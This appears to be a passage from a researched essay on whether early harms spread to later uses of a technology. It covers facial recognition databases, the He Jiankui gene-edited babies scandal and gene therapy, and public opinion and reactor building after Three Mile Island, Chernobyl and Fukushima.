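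Convenient uses help the police more directly by supplying photographs. More than 275 law enforcement agencies in Florida can use a system that searches over 25 million driving licence photographs and mugshots, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Tampa International Airport Police*. Most of the drivers presumably posed only to get a licence, and the police could use the pictures without anyone changing their mind about surveillance. Woodward warned of this "function creep" in 2001, arguing that officials could easily link databases designed for different purposes. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE is now building a common layer to connect data from its enforcement systems.

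People can distinguish between uses of facial recognition more easily than those uses can be kept separate in practice. A city can ban its police from scanning crowds, but this does little to separate the uses if officers can still search everyone's licence photograph. Europe's ban on scraping addresses this problem better because it limits how companies and governments collect images of faces, though it doesn't apply to photographs that people have to give the state.

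## Gene editing: whether a scandal over embryos spread to medical treatment

The uses of gene editing are easier to separate than those of facial recognition, where police can search photographs that people gave for another purpose. A doctor treating a sick patient and a scientist altering an embryo may use the same molecular tool, but they use it on different cells and usually in different clinics. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, other scientists could therefore condemn his experiment without condemning their own work. This gave them an unusually good chance of confining the damage from the scandal.

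### Body cells and embryos

Gene editing changes the DNA inside a living cell. With the best-known tool, CRISPR, scientists cut the DNA at a chosen point and rely on the cell to repair the cut, ideally with the correction they want. Base editing, a newer version, changes a single letter of the DNA without cutting both strands, so the repair can go wrong in fewer ways.

When doctors use gene editing to treat a patient, they edit body cells, such as those of the blood or liver. A mistake may injure or kill the patient, but the patient's children are very unlikely to inherit it. Editing a newly fertilised egg changes the cell from which every other cell in the body will descend, including future eggs or sperm, so the child can pass on the change, or a mistake, to later generations.

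Embryo editing attracts investors partly because it could be cheap. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), treatments for living patients often cost millions of dollars each, while one entrepreneur said editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand. But CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism), and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells contain a faulty edit and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

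### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls from the edited embryos, and another later had one child.

The news broke on the eve of an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui was due to speak, according to the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018). More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so. By the end of the summit that week, its organisers had called the experiment irresponsible. Their closing statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), criticised its weak medical reason, poor study design,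 failure to protect participants and lack of openness.

The medical reason for editing the embryos was weak because clinics can already wash the sperm of a man with HIV so that neither the mother nor the embryo catches the virus. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts that people asked what unmet medical need could have justified the editing. One of the twins also kept a working copy of the targeted gene, so she probably gained no resistance to HIV.

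In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. It also convicted two collaborators and found that the team had forged ethics documents. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but no specific criminal penalty until March 2021, when an amendment to its criminal law set a maximum sentence of seven years. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement. In 2021 the committee recommended registering gene-editing trials and giving people a way to report suspect ones, though WHO can't force countries to follow its advice. These measures did not stop doctors from using gene editing to treat patients.

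### Whose failure it was

Some scientists at the summit blamed one man. *The Scandal and the Summit*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of embryo editing, quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo as saying that "the failure was his" and not the scientific community's. Charo thought there were already enough rules. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, worried that such a bad first use might "create an imperative to clamp down".

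Critics thought the profession had failed too. After the first summit, in 2015, the organisers had said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there was broad agreement in society. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) pointed out that He Jiankui had violated this condition, and argued that self-regulation had failed. It was right that a declaration without penalties had not prevented the experiment. Several American scientists had also known about the plan and not made it public, so it is misleading to say that He Jiankui acted entirely alone.

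Scientists had distinguished treatment from inherited changes well before the scandal. In 2015, Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing gene-editing treatments, and four colleagues warned in *Nature* that an outcry over edited embryos could hinder treatments whose effects are not inherited. Companies like his had a financial reason to insist on the distinction, but it also rests on a biological difference. Journalists could explain it in two sentences, as the Associated Press did in *Most Americans support gene editing to protect babies, poll finds*, published by PBS.

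### What surveys found before and after

Americans answered one major poll on gene editing before the scandal and another soon after. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reports a survey of 2,537 adults in April and May 2018. AP-NORC's *Human Genetic Engineering* describes a poll of 1,067 adults in mid-December, less than three weeks after the news. VOA Learning English gives the December poll's figures on editing embryos to prevent disease.

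| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Funk and Hefferon, before | Changing a baby's genetic characteristics to treat a serious disease it would have at birth | 72% appropriate, 27% taking technology too far |
| Funk and Hefferon, before | Doing so to make the baby more intelligent | 19% appropriate, 80% too far |
| Funk and Hefferon, before | Developing gene editing for babies by testing it on human embryos | 33% appropriate, 65% too far |
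| AP-NORC, after | Editing embryos to prevent a fatal disease | 71% in favour |
| AP-NORC, after | Editing embryos to prevent a condition such as blindness | 65% in favour |
| AP-NORC, after | Editing an adult's genes to prevent or cure a genetic disorder, without changing the genes of offspring | 56% in favour, 17% opposed, 27% neither |
| AP-NORC, after | Federal funding for tests on human embryos | 26% in favour, 48% opposed, 25% neither |

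The similar figures of 72% and 71% don't establish that the scandal had no effect, because the questions were different. One was about whether treating a serious disease was appropriate, and the other was about preventing a fatal one. That difference could hide a fall of several points, although a collapse in support is unlikely. The polls also can't show whether Americans' views of treatment changed, because only the second included a question about adults.

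The public seems to have cared less than scientists did about the distinction between editing embryos and editing children or adults. *Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines* (Critchley, Nicol and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier survey of 12,562 social media users, most of them young men. Of these respondents, 63% supported editing embryos to prevent a life-threatening disease and 59% supported editing children or adults to cure one, even though the question about embryos said future generations would be free of the disease. People objected much more to enhancement than to inherited changes. A 2019 Chinese survey, cited in *Making sense of it all*, had a similar pattern. More than 60% supported therapeutic editing in adults and children, while nearly 70% did not support uses such as raising IQ.

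Wording has a large effect on these answers. ISAAA's *Biotech Research Perceived With Caution Globally, but Most Support Gene Editing* (2020) summarises a Pew survey of 20 countries, conducted between October 2019 and March 2020, in which a median of 63% called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Yet Undark notes that in the same survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of using gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth.

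The best before-and-after evidence comes from Japan, where Watanabe, Saito and colleagues surveyed people in March 2016, January 2018 and January 2019 (*Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology*, 2020). They asked those who had heard of gene editing which kind of media coverage had made the strongest impression on them. The share who chose coverage of fertilised human eggs rose from 16% in 2018 to 25% in 2019. Over the same year, the share worried about adopting the technology rose from 64% to 74%, and the share looking forward to it fell from 70% to 65%.

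Watanabe and colleagues then estimated how each kind of coverage was related to people's overall view, compared with coverage that only explained the technology. People who chose coverage of embryos were 12 percentage points more likely to have a negative view in 2018, and 29 points more likely in 2019. People who chose medical coverage were 26 points more likely to have a positive view in 2018, but only 13.5 points more likely in 2019.

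The fall of nearly 13 points for medical coverage could be chance, since a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors puts its margin of error at about 15 points. If the fall were real, it would be direct evidence of spillover from embryos to medicine. The increase of 17 points for embryo coverage slightly exceeds its margin of about 16 points. Watanabe and colleagues also conclude that the scandal did not affect views of gene-edited plants and fish, but their estimates for that coverage are about as imprecise.

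The Japanese surveys have other weaknesses. Each used a new set of volunteers from an online panel. The share of respondents who had heard of gene editing rose from 29% in 2016 to 52% in 2019, and many of the newcomers may have heard of it only because of the twins. Average opinion among people who knew about gene editing could therefore have worsened even if nobody changed their mind. The most dramatic result, a fall in positive attitudes from 46% in 2016 to 28% in 2019, is also unreliable because the researchers changed the format of the question.

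Researchers could have isolated the immediate effect if a survey had been under way that week, by comparing people who answered just before the news with similar people who answered just after it. The lasting effect is much harder to isolate, even by questioning the same people again years later, because the news reached every country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and people soon began to hear about patients whom gene editing had helped.

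### What happened to treatment

In February 2019, three months after He Jiankui's announcement, two companies reported treating their first patient with the therapy now called Casgevy. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming stem cells and edit them to produce the type of haemoglobin people normally make before birth. They then destroy the patient's remaining stem cells with chemotherapy and return the edited ones. In the main trial for sickle cell disease, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In December 2023 Casgevy became the first CRISPR therapy approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

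KJ Muldoon's treatment was more experimental. Soon after his birth in 2024, doctors in Philadelphia found that he had a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills infants. They designed a base-editing therapy for his mutation in about six months and gave him the first dose in February 2025. According to Undark, the therapy entered his liver cells and changed a single letter of his DNA. He went home that June.

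These cases show that the scandal did not stop treatment. They don't rule out that it caused a delay, but one is hard to find. The obvious obstacles to wider use are the price and, for Casgevy, the chemotherapy it requires, and neither is related to embryos.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

An earlier disaster involved medical treatment itself. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a disorder that, like KJ's, lets ammonia build up in the blood. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that diet and drugs controlled his illness well and that he stood to gain little from the trial he joined in 1999, which was mainly meant to find the right dose. Researchers in Philadelphia used a modified virus to carry a working gene into his liver. This older kind of gene therapy adds a gene instead of editing the faulty one.

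Gelsinger died four days later. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, the virus set off an extreme immune response that caused his organs to fail, and two monkeys had earlier developed similar fatal liver damage. The consent form did not mention the monkeys, and the scientist who led the research institute had a stake in a company that could profit from the work. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust* quotes Gelsinger's father as writing that all research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system.

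Five children in gene therapy trials for a severe immune disorder later developed leukaemia, and one died. The virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it next to a gene that can cause cancer. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells, then eased the ban in April.

The number of trials doesn't support the claim in *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* that the deaths and cancers basically brought the development of gene therapies to a halt. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, count peaks of 117 new trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008, and they attribute the declines after such peaks to reports of harmful side effects. Their database contains 2,335 trials from 1989 to 2015, including 521 from 2012 or later.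 Even if every year of the 1990s had matched the 1999 peak, more than 640 trials, or over 50 a year, must have begun or won approval between 2000 and 2011.

The effect on funding is less clear. About 95% of the trials in the database were in early phases, which are relatively cheap, so funding could have fallen much further than the number of trials. Hanna and colleagues think investors returned after the European Union approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. But Glybera's adoption failed even though there was no scandal. It cost about €1.1 million per patient, and the French health authority did not recommend it because the benefit was too small.

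A strong objection to blaming Gelsinger's death for the slow progress of gene therapy is that the science was not ready. *DNA as Therapeutics* says that little progress had been made since the first trial in 1990. The viruses of that period could provoke the immune system or insert genes in dangerous places, and finding safer ones would have taken years even if Gelsinger's death had never become known. This undermines the idea that public fear held back a treatment that already worked, though his death did help show regulators and researchers how dangerous the viruses were.

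A similar death in 2022 did not gain that reputation. According to Undark, a 27-year-old man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died from an immune response to the virus that carried his CRISPR therapy. The FDA approved Casgevy the following year. Doctors edit the cells for Casgevy outside the body and do not inject a virus, so the death was weak evidence about its safety. By then the field also had successes as well as failures.

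### Why the damage stayed with embryos

Gelsinger's death was evidence about the safety of treatment, while He Jiankui's experiment provided almost no evidence about the risks to patients of editing their blood cells. Gelsinger's doctors worked at a leading university in a trial that regulators had allowed, so other gene therapists could not easily disown them. It was easier to disown He Jiankui because he had broken a rule that the profession had already published.

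It is harder to judge how much scientists' condemnation helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Many people already supported gene editing against disease, whether in embryos or adults, and may not have needed scientists to distinguish it from the experiment that caused the scandal. The condemnation may have mattered more to legislators, who could have responded with a broad ban. The United States already had a narrow one. Since about 2015, Congress's annual spending bills have included a clause that prevents the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

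### The companies now pursuing embryo editing

Organisations that represent gene therapy still fear spillover. In May 2025 three of them called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on inherited gene editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) warns that moving too soon could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole. The organisations also wanted to deny money and academic rewards to researchers who went ahead without approval. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated their call that November, after news that companies were planning to edit embryos.

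Two of those companies have since closed. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and that Manhattan Genomics shut down after its founders fell out. Cathy Tie, one of the founders, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to get around the federal restrictions by using state "Right to Try" laws. A third company, Preventive, has $30 million from investors including Coinbase head Brian Armstrong and OpenAI head Sam Altman. It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

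The science has also advanced. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used base editing on human embryos, which may make it possible to engineer them. According to a headline ISCT lists from the same month, the method fixes some mutations and creates others. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients can still pass a disease to their children after doctors have corrected their body cells, so successful treatment may increase demand for embryo editing.

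Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease, because most can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples whom testing could not help, though there may be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who are certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. Some entrepreneurs conclude that the real market is enhancement, the use Americans reject most firmly.

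A scandal over an enhanced baby could therefore be harder to confine than the one in 2018. Preventive says its team includes a co-inventor of prime editing, a precise form of CRISPR that researchers are also developing for patients. If such a company harmed a child, scientists would have more trouble describing those responsible as outsiders.

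## Nuclear power: how long the effect lasts and how much the accidents caused

Gene therapists could distance their work from He Jiankui's because he had edited different cells for a different purpose. After Hiroshima, the builders of nuclear power stations could not separate their work from the bomb in this way, because reactors and atomic bombs both release energy by splitting uranium or plutonium atoms, and the same governments developed both. If an early harm reliably turned people against later civilian uses, nuclear power should have been unpopular from the start.

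Yet Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, concludes from long-running polls that a vast majority of Americans supported nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents three to one in a mid-1970s Harris poll, and two to one in October 1978. Other pollsters found smaller majorities or none. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which 48% wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not. There is less evidence for the years just after the bombing, because Rosa's earliest series begins in 1969.

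### Atoms for Peace and the dormant fear

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The campaign that followed, Atoms for Peace, promoted reactors, medical isotopes and cheap electricity. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, regards it mainly as propaganda against the fear of nuclear weapons, according to Big Think's *The Historic Roots, and Impacts, of Our Nuclear Fear*. That fear grew in March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Because the campaign had already begun, the incident can explain only its later years.

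Weart's *Images of nuclear energy* argues that people had attached strong images to nuclear energy, including uncanny scientists with mysterious rays, mutant monsters, a technological utopia and the end of the world. Some of these images were older than the bomb. Atoms for Peace appealed to the hopeful ones, but the frightening ones persisted. In this account, the fear lay dormant until people began to distrust the industry and officials in charge of reactors. In Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited*, Weart calls a significant part of the fear of reactors "displaced fear of nuclear war".

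If Weart is right, opposition to reactors should rise and fall with the fear of war as well as with accidents. Some evidence supports this. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports Rosa's finding that American opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, when no major reactor accident occurred, and that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. But in March 1999, years after the Cold War ended, a poll cited by Rosa found 60% of Americans against building more nuclear plants and 26% in favour. Weart's theory is also hard to disprove, because a dormant fear can explain decades of support as well as the opposition that followed.

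### American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Popular accounts of nuclear power begin on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its coolant and partly melted. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists how many reactors American utilities and government agencies ordered and cancelled each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at end of year |
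|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 87 |

Orders for US reactors fell by 95% between 1973 and 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't have caused that collapse. Before the accident, utilities had also already cancelled 53 (43%) of the 124 orders they would cancel by 2003. Hultman and Koomey (2013) similarly found that 40% of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

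The main reason was that utilities had overestimated future demand. According to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the oil shocks of the 1970s, but by only about 3% a year afterward. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more generating capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 the national margin was 35%, and it stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984.

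Reactors were also getting slower and more expensive to build. Companies had started some with as little as 10% of the design finished. Interest rates then reached about 20% between 1979 and 1981, which greatly raised costs for projects that had to borrow for years before selling any electricity. A 1978 law also opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to bear the cost of overruns themselves. Costs rose in France, West Germany and Britain too, although none of them had a comparable accident.

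### What the accident changed

Almost all Americans heard about Three Mile Island, and many took it as a warning. In three early polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that it was a freak event. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. The lead fell to 1 point just afterwards, recovered to 19 by August and stood at 12 in January 1980. Supporters had therefore regained nearly half of their lost lead within nine months, despite a second dip in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident.

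Gallup's polls on local plants show a larger change, but most of it probably came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their area in 1976 and 60% did in April 1979, days after the accident. But a Harris poll had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and when another pollster repeated the Harris question after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

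Public demand for stricter rules changed more clearly. The share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident, then fell to 55% in 1980. 1979 was the first year since 1968 in which the regulator issued no full-power operating licences, and it then required substantial changes to reactors. Koomey accepts that these changes raised costs and delayed plants under construction. The delays were longest for plants begun in 1973 and 1974, perhaps because they were far enough along in 1979 to be hard to modify.

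Yet the use of nuclear power kept growing. The regulator issued 51 more full-power licences between 1980 and 1996, and American reactors produced three times as much electricity in 2003 as in 1979. Output rose partly because utilities finished reactors they had ordered before 1974, and partly because they ran their reactors better. In 1979 the average reactor produced 58% of what it could have produced at full power all year, and in 2003 it produced 88%.

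### Whether the accident prevented a recovery

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that Hultman and Koomey understate the accident's effect. It points out that utilities cancelled 32 American reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor may cost a utility hundreds of millions of dollars, while cancelling an order before construction starts may cost little, so something serious must have changed.

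Poberejsky and Gex estimate the effect of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other countries that reproduces the American nuclear record before 1979. They use the combination's later record to estimate what the United States would have done without the accident, and conclude that the country could have had about 200 more reactors today.

This estimate is probably much too high. Poberejsky and Gex use data on reactor construction, which lags behind orders by years. In 1978 American companies were still building reactors ordered before 1974, so a comparison based on construction could make the industry look healthy when it had almost no new customers. Other countries also did not have America's surplus of power stations. The wave of cancellations coincided with the highest interest rates of the period, which would have led companies to cancel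 some half-built reactors anyway.

Cost and public opposition overlap as explanations, however. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. The finding is only suggestive, but some of the "economic" trouble of the 1970s may have come from opponents who demanded changes and delays. AI Impacts dates the effect of regulation and opposition on nuclear costs to around 1970. This supports the view that opposition matters, but not that the Three Mile Island accident created it, since the accident happened nine years later.

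### Chernobyl and reactor building across countries

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was a far worse accident. It spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and more than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and clean-up. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates Chernobyl's effect on reactor building in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. It compares the average yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after the accident, so that permanent differences between countries, such as size, don't distort the result.

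After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year. The 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 added an average of 0.7 fewer each, or about ten fewer a year in total. The other 19 showed no change in the simplest calculation. When the researchers adjusted for national income or each country's long-term trend, the other 19 also slowed, by about 0.3 reactors a year, but the democracies slowed by 1.0 to 1.2.

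A comparison of before and after can't separate Chernobyl's effect from the effects of other changes in the mid-1980s. The price of oil, for example, roughly halved in early 1986, which made alternatives to fossil fuels less attractive. The timing is also a reason for doubt, because a reactor takes at least five years to build. If Chernobyl had mainly discouraged new projects, the number starting up should have fallen in the 1990s, but Makarin and colleagues find a sharp drop in 1986. Qian (2023) offers a partial explanation in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*: democracies took longer to finish reactors already under construction.

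The United States had more reactors than any other country but fits the theory worst. Its last reactor order came eight years before Chernobyl. The number of operable reactors rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990, then stopped growing because utilities had almost no reactors left to finish. At most, Chernobyl could have prevented a revival in orders.

### How the fossil fuel industry used the accident

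Makarin and colleagues have better evidence about politics. They argue that coal, oil and gas interests used the alarm over Chernobyl to turn democratic politicians against nuclear power, a competing energy source. They test this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that an event should affect with the change in a group it should not.

Suppose that before the accident an oil company gives politicians $10,000 per election and a company in another industry gives $20,000. Afterwards the oil company gives $16,000 and the other company $22,000. Someone who looked only at the oil company would credit the accident with a rise of $6,000. But the other company also gave $2,000 more, perhaps because campaigns had become more expensive. Difference-in-differences subtracts this general rise:

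(16,000 − 10,000) − (22,000 − 20,000) = $4,000

The answer is right only if the oil company's donations would also have risen by $2,000 without the accident. Nobody can observe that, but Makarin and colleagues support the assumption by reporting that the two groups' donations followed similar trends before the accident.

In their data, donations from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to those from other companies in the election cycle that ended in 1986, and by about 49% over the following decade. Both estimates are uncertain, statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The 1986 cycle had also begun more than a year before the Chernobyl accident, and oil companies had other reasons to seek help from Congress that year. More strikingly, members of Congress who had received more fossil fuel money were more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident,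 but not before it. This pattern was strongest when the vote was close. But the companies may have been rewarding politicians who had already changed their minds.

Britain provides a cleaner comparison, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members' anti-nuclear speeches increased by about 1.5 a year more than other members' did. The average member made one such speech every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase, and the miners' members did not speak more about health or nuclear weapons, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

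But their speeches increased mainly from 1987, not in the months just after the accident. The government had defeated a long miners' strike in 1985 and was closing pits, and it saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. Miners' representatives had strong reasons to attack nuclear power even without Chernobyl. The accident may have given them a better argument for a position they already held. If so, an accident can still affect politics after most of the public has lost interest, provided an organised group benefits from bringing it up.

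Evidence from Sweden suggests that the Chernobyl accident directly affected how people voted. Rain deposited much more radioactive caesium in some municipalities than in others, and the pattern had little to do with local politics. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) finds that people in the more contaminated places were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. These voters had fallout on their own land, so people who only saw the accident on television may not have reacted the same way.

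### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed around 20,000 people in Japan and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, where three reactor cores melted. Poberejsky and Gex note that the Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and met waves of similar height, but shut down safely behind a much higher sea wall, and people used it as a refuge. Hardly anyone outside Japan has heard of Onagawa, although its survival was good evidence that better management could have prevented the disaster at Fukushima.

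Researchers in Switzerland happened to survey people shortly before the accident, so they could question the same people again afterwards. Surveying different people each time shows only the net change. If support falls from 50% to 44%, 6% of people may have turned against nuclear power and nobody in favour of it, or 20% may have turned against it and 14% in favour. The first would suggest a specific reaction to the accident, and the second that many people had no firm opinion.

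*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) surveyed the same 463 people in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011, and found that the Fukushima accident lowered acceptance. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) compared the answers of 790 people five months before the accident and directly after it. Both times, trust strongly influenced how people saw the risks and benefits, and this in turn influenced their acceptance. Like the research on the gene-editing scandal, these studies had no unaffected group for comparison.

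The public's sense of GM food's benefits fell during the scare and did not recover. By contrast, *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that Swiss news coverage of nuclear power's benefits returned to about the level before the accident, although coverage of its drawbacks stayed high. Electricity is useful to everyone, and a country that closes its reactors has to get it from somewhere else.

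Reactions to the accidents differed widely between countries. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* uses a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries and finds that support fell more in countries near Japan and in those with new reactors under construction. It made no difference whether a country already produced nuclear power or how free its press was. The lack of a press effect is surprising if media coverage turns accidents into public alarm. In Britain, opposition to nuclear power fell after Fukushima, according to PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?*. Reactions abroad to Three Mile Island were also mixed. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, although 76% of the French thought the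 accident was serious.

*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that three years after Fukushima, people near the study site had regained much of their acceptance of nuclear power, including those whose acceptance had fallen most. But they were more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less willing to tolerate even minor incidents.

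### Germany's exit

Outside Japan, Germany reacted most dramatically to the Fukushima accident. Three days afterward, the government suspended its recent decision to let reactors run longer. Within three months, before investigators had established what had gone wrong, it had committed the country to closing all its reactors by 2022.

The exit was an old policy, however. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in the early 2000s, and Angela Merkel's coalition had reversed it only in October 2010, five months before the accident. After the accident, opinion among the coalition's own supporters shifted strongly against nuclear power, so it risked losing votes if it kept the reversal. Fukushima probably decided when Germany would close its reactors, but the country had a large anti-nuclear movement and a phase-out plan long before. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, more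 than a decade after alarm over the accident revived the plan.

### The health cost of burning fossil fuels instead

Coal and gas plants pollute the air every day, while a reactor releases almost no pollution unless there is an accident. A country that gives up nuclear power may therefore harm more people than it protects. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima had a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because power companies burned more fossil fuel. Weart, in *Death Rays*, gives a figure of about 30,000 premature deaths from air pollution after the closures in Japan and Germany, but cites no source.

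Makarin and colleagues have also made a much larger estimate for the whole world. They use satellite data to measure how far air pollution falls in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opens, and convert this into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiply the annual slowdown of 0.301 reactors by 34 countries and 38 years:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

389 × 816,000 ≈ 317 million years of life

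They warn readers not to take the total literally, since the pollution data begin only in 2001. The total is also doubtful because it applies the benefit of a whole plant to each of the 389 reactors, and many plants have two or more. The calculation assumes that Chernobyl caused the entire slowdown, yet the American part of the total, 141 million years, depends on 173 missing reactors in a country where utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978.

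Poberejsky and Gex's estimate for the United States is very different, at 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020. If each person who died lost ten years of life, that would be 23 million years, about a sixth of the estimate by Makarin and colleagues, even though Poberejsky and Gex count from an earlier accident. Their estimate also depends on an implausible alternative history in which nuclear plants supply about 94% of American electricity.

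Even so, replacing a working reactor with coal almost certainly kills people. The estimate for Germany is more credible than the others because it concerns reactors that existed and then closed. Deaths that result from never building a reactor are much harder to estimate. Makarin and colleagues also could not estimate how many accidents the unbuilt reactors might have had. But they found that democracies kept older reactors running after Chernobyl and that older reactors have more accidents, so the reaction to Chernobyl may have made the remaining plants less safe.

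### The revival

Corey Hinderstein, who writes on nuclear policy for the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (2026) that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time". American support for nuclear energy, however, has risen and fallen since Chernobyl. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57% favoured using it in 1994, eight years after the accident. Support reached 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and rose to 61% in 2025.

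Makarin and colleagues attribute the fall in support after 2010 to Fukushima, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, four years after the accident. If fear were the main cause, support should have been lowest soon after it happened. Gallup connects the 2016 result with low gas prices, which gave people less reason to want nuclear power, and suggests that inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover.

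Governments and companies have also become more interested in nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to expand it, with a goal of 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050, according to Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype* reports that large technology companies are signing long-term contracts for nuclear electricity and investing in firms that design smaller reactors. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) links the renewed interest abroad to the war. The war probably doesn't explain American opinion, since Gallup found no significant increase in energy worries after it began.

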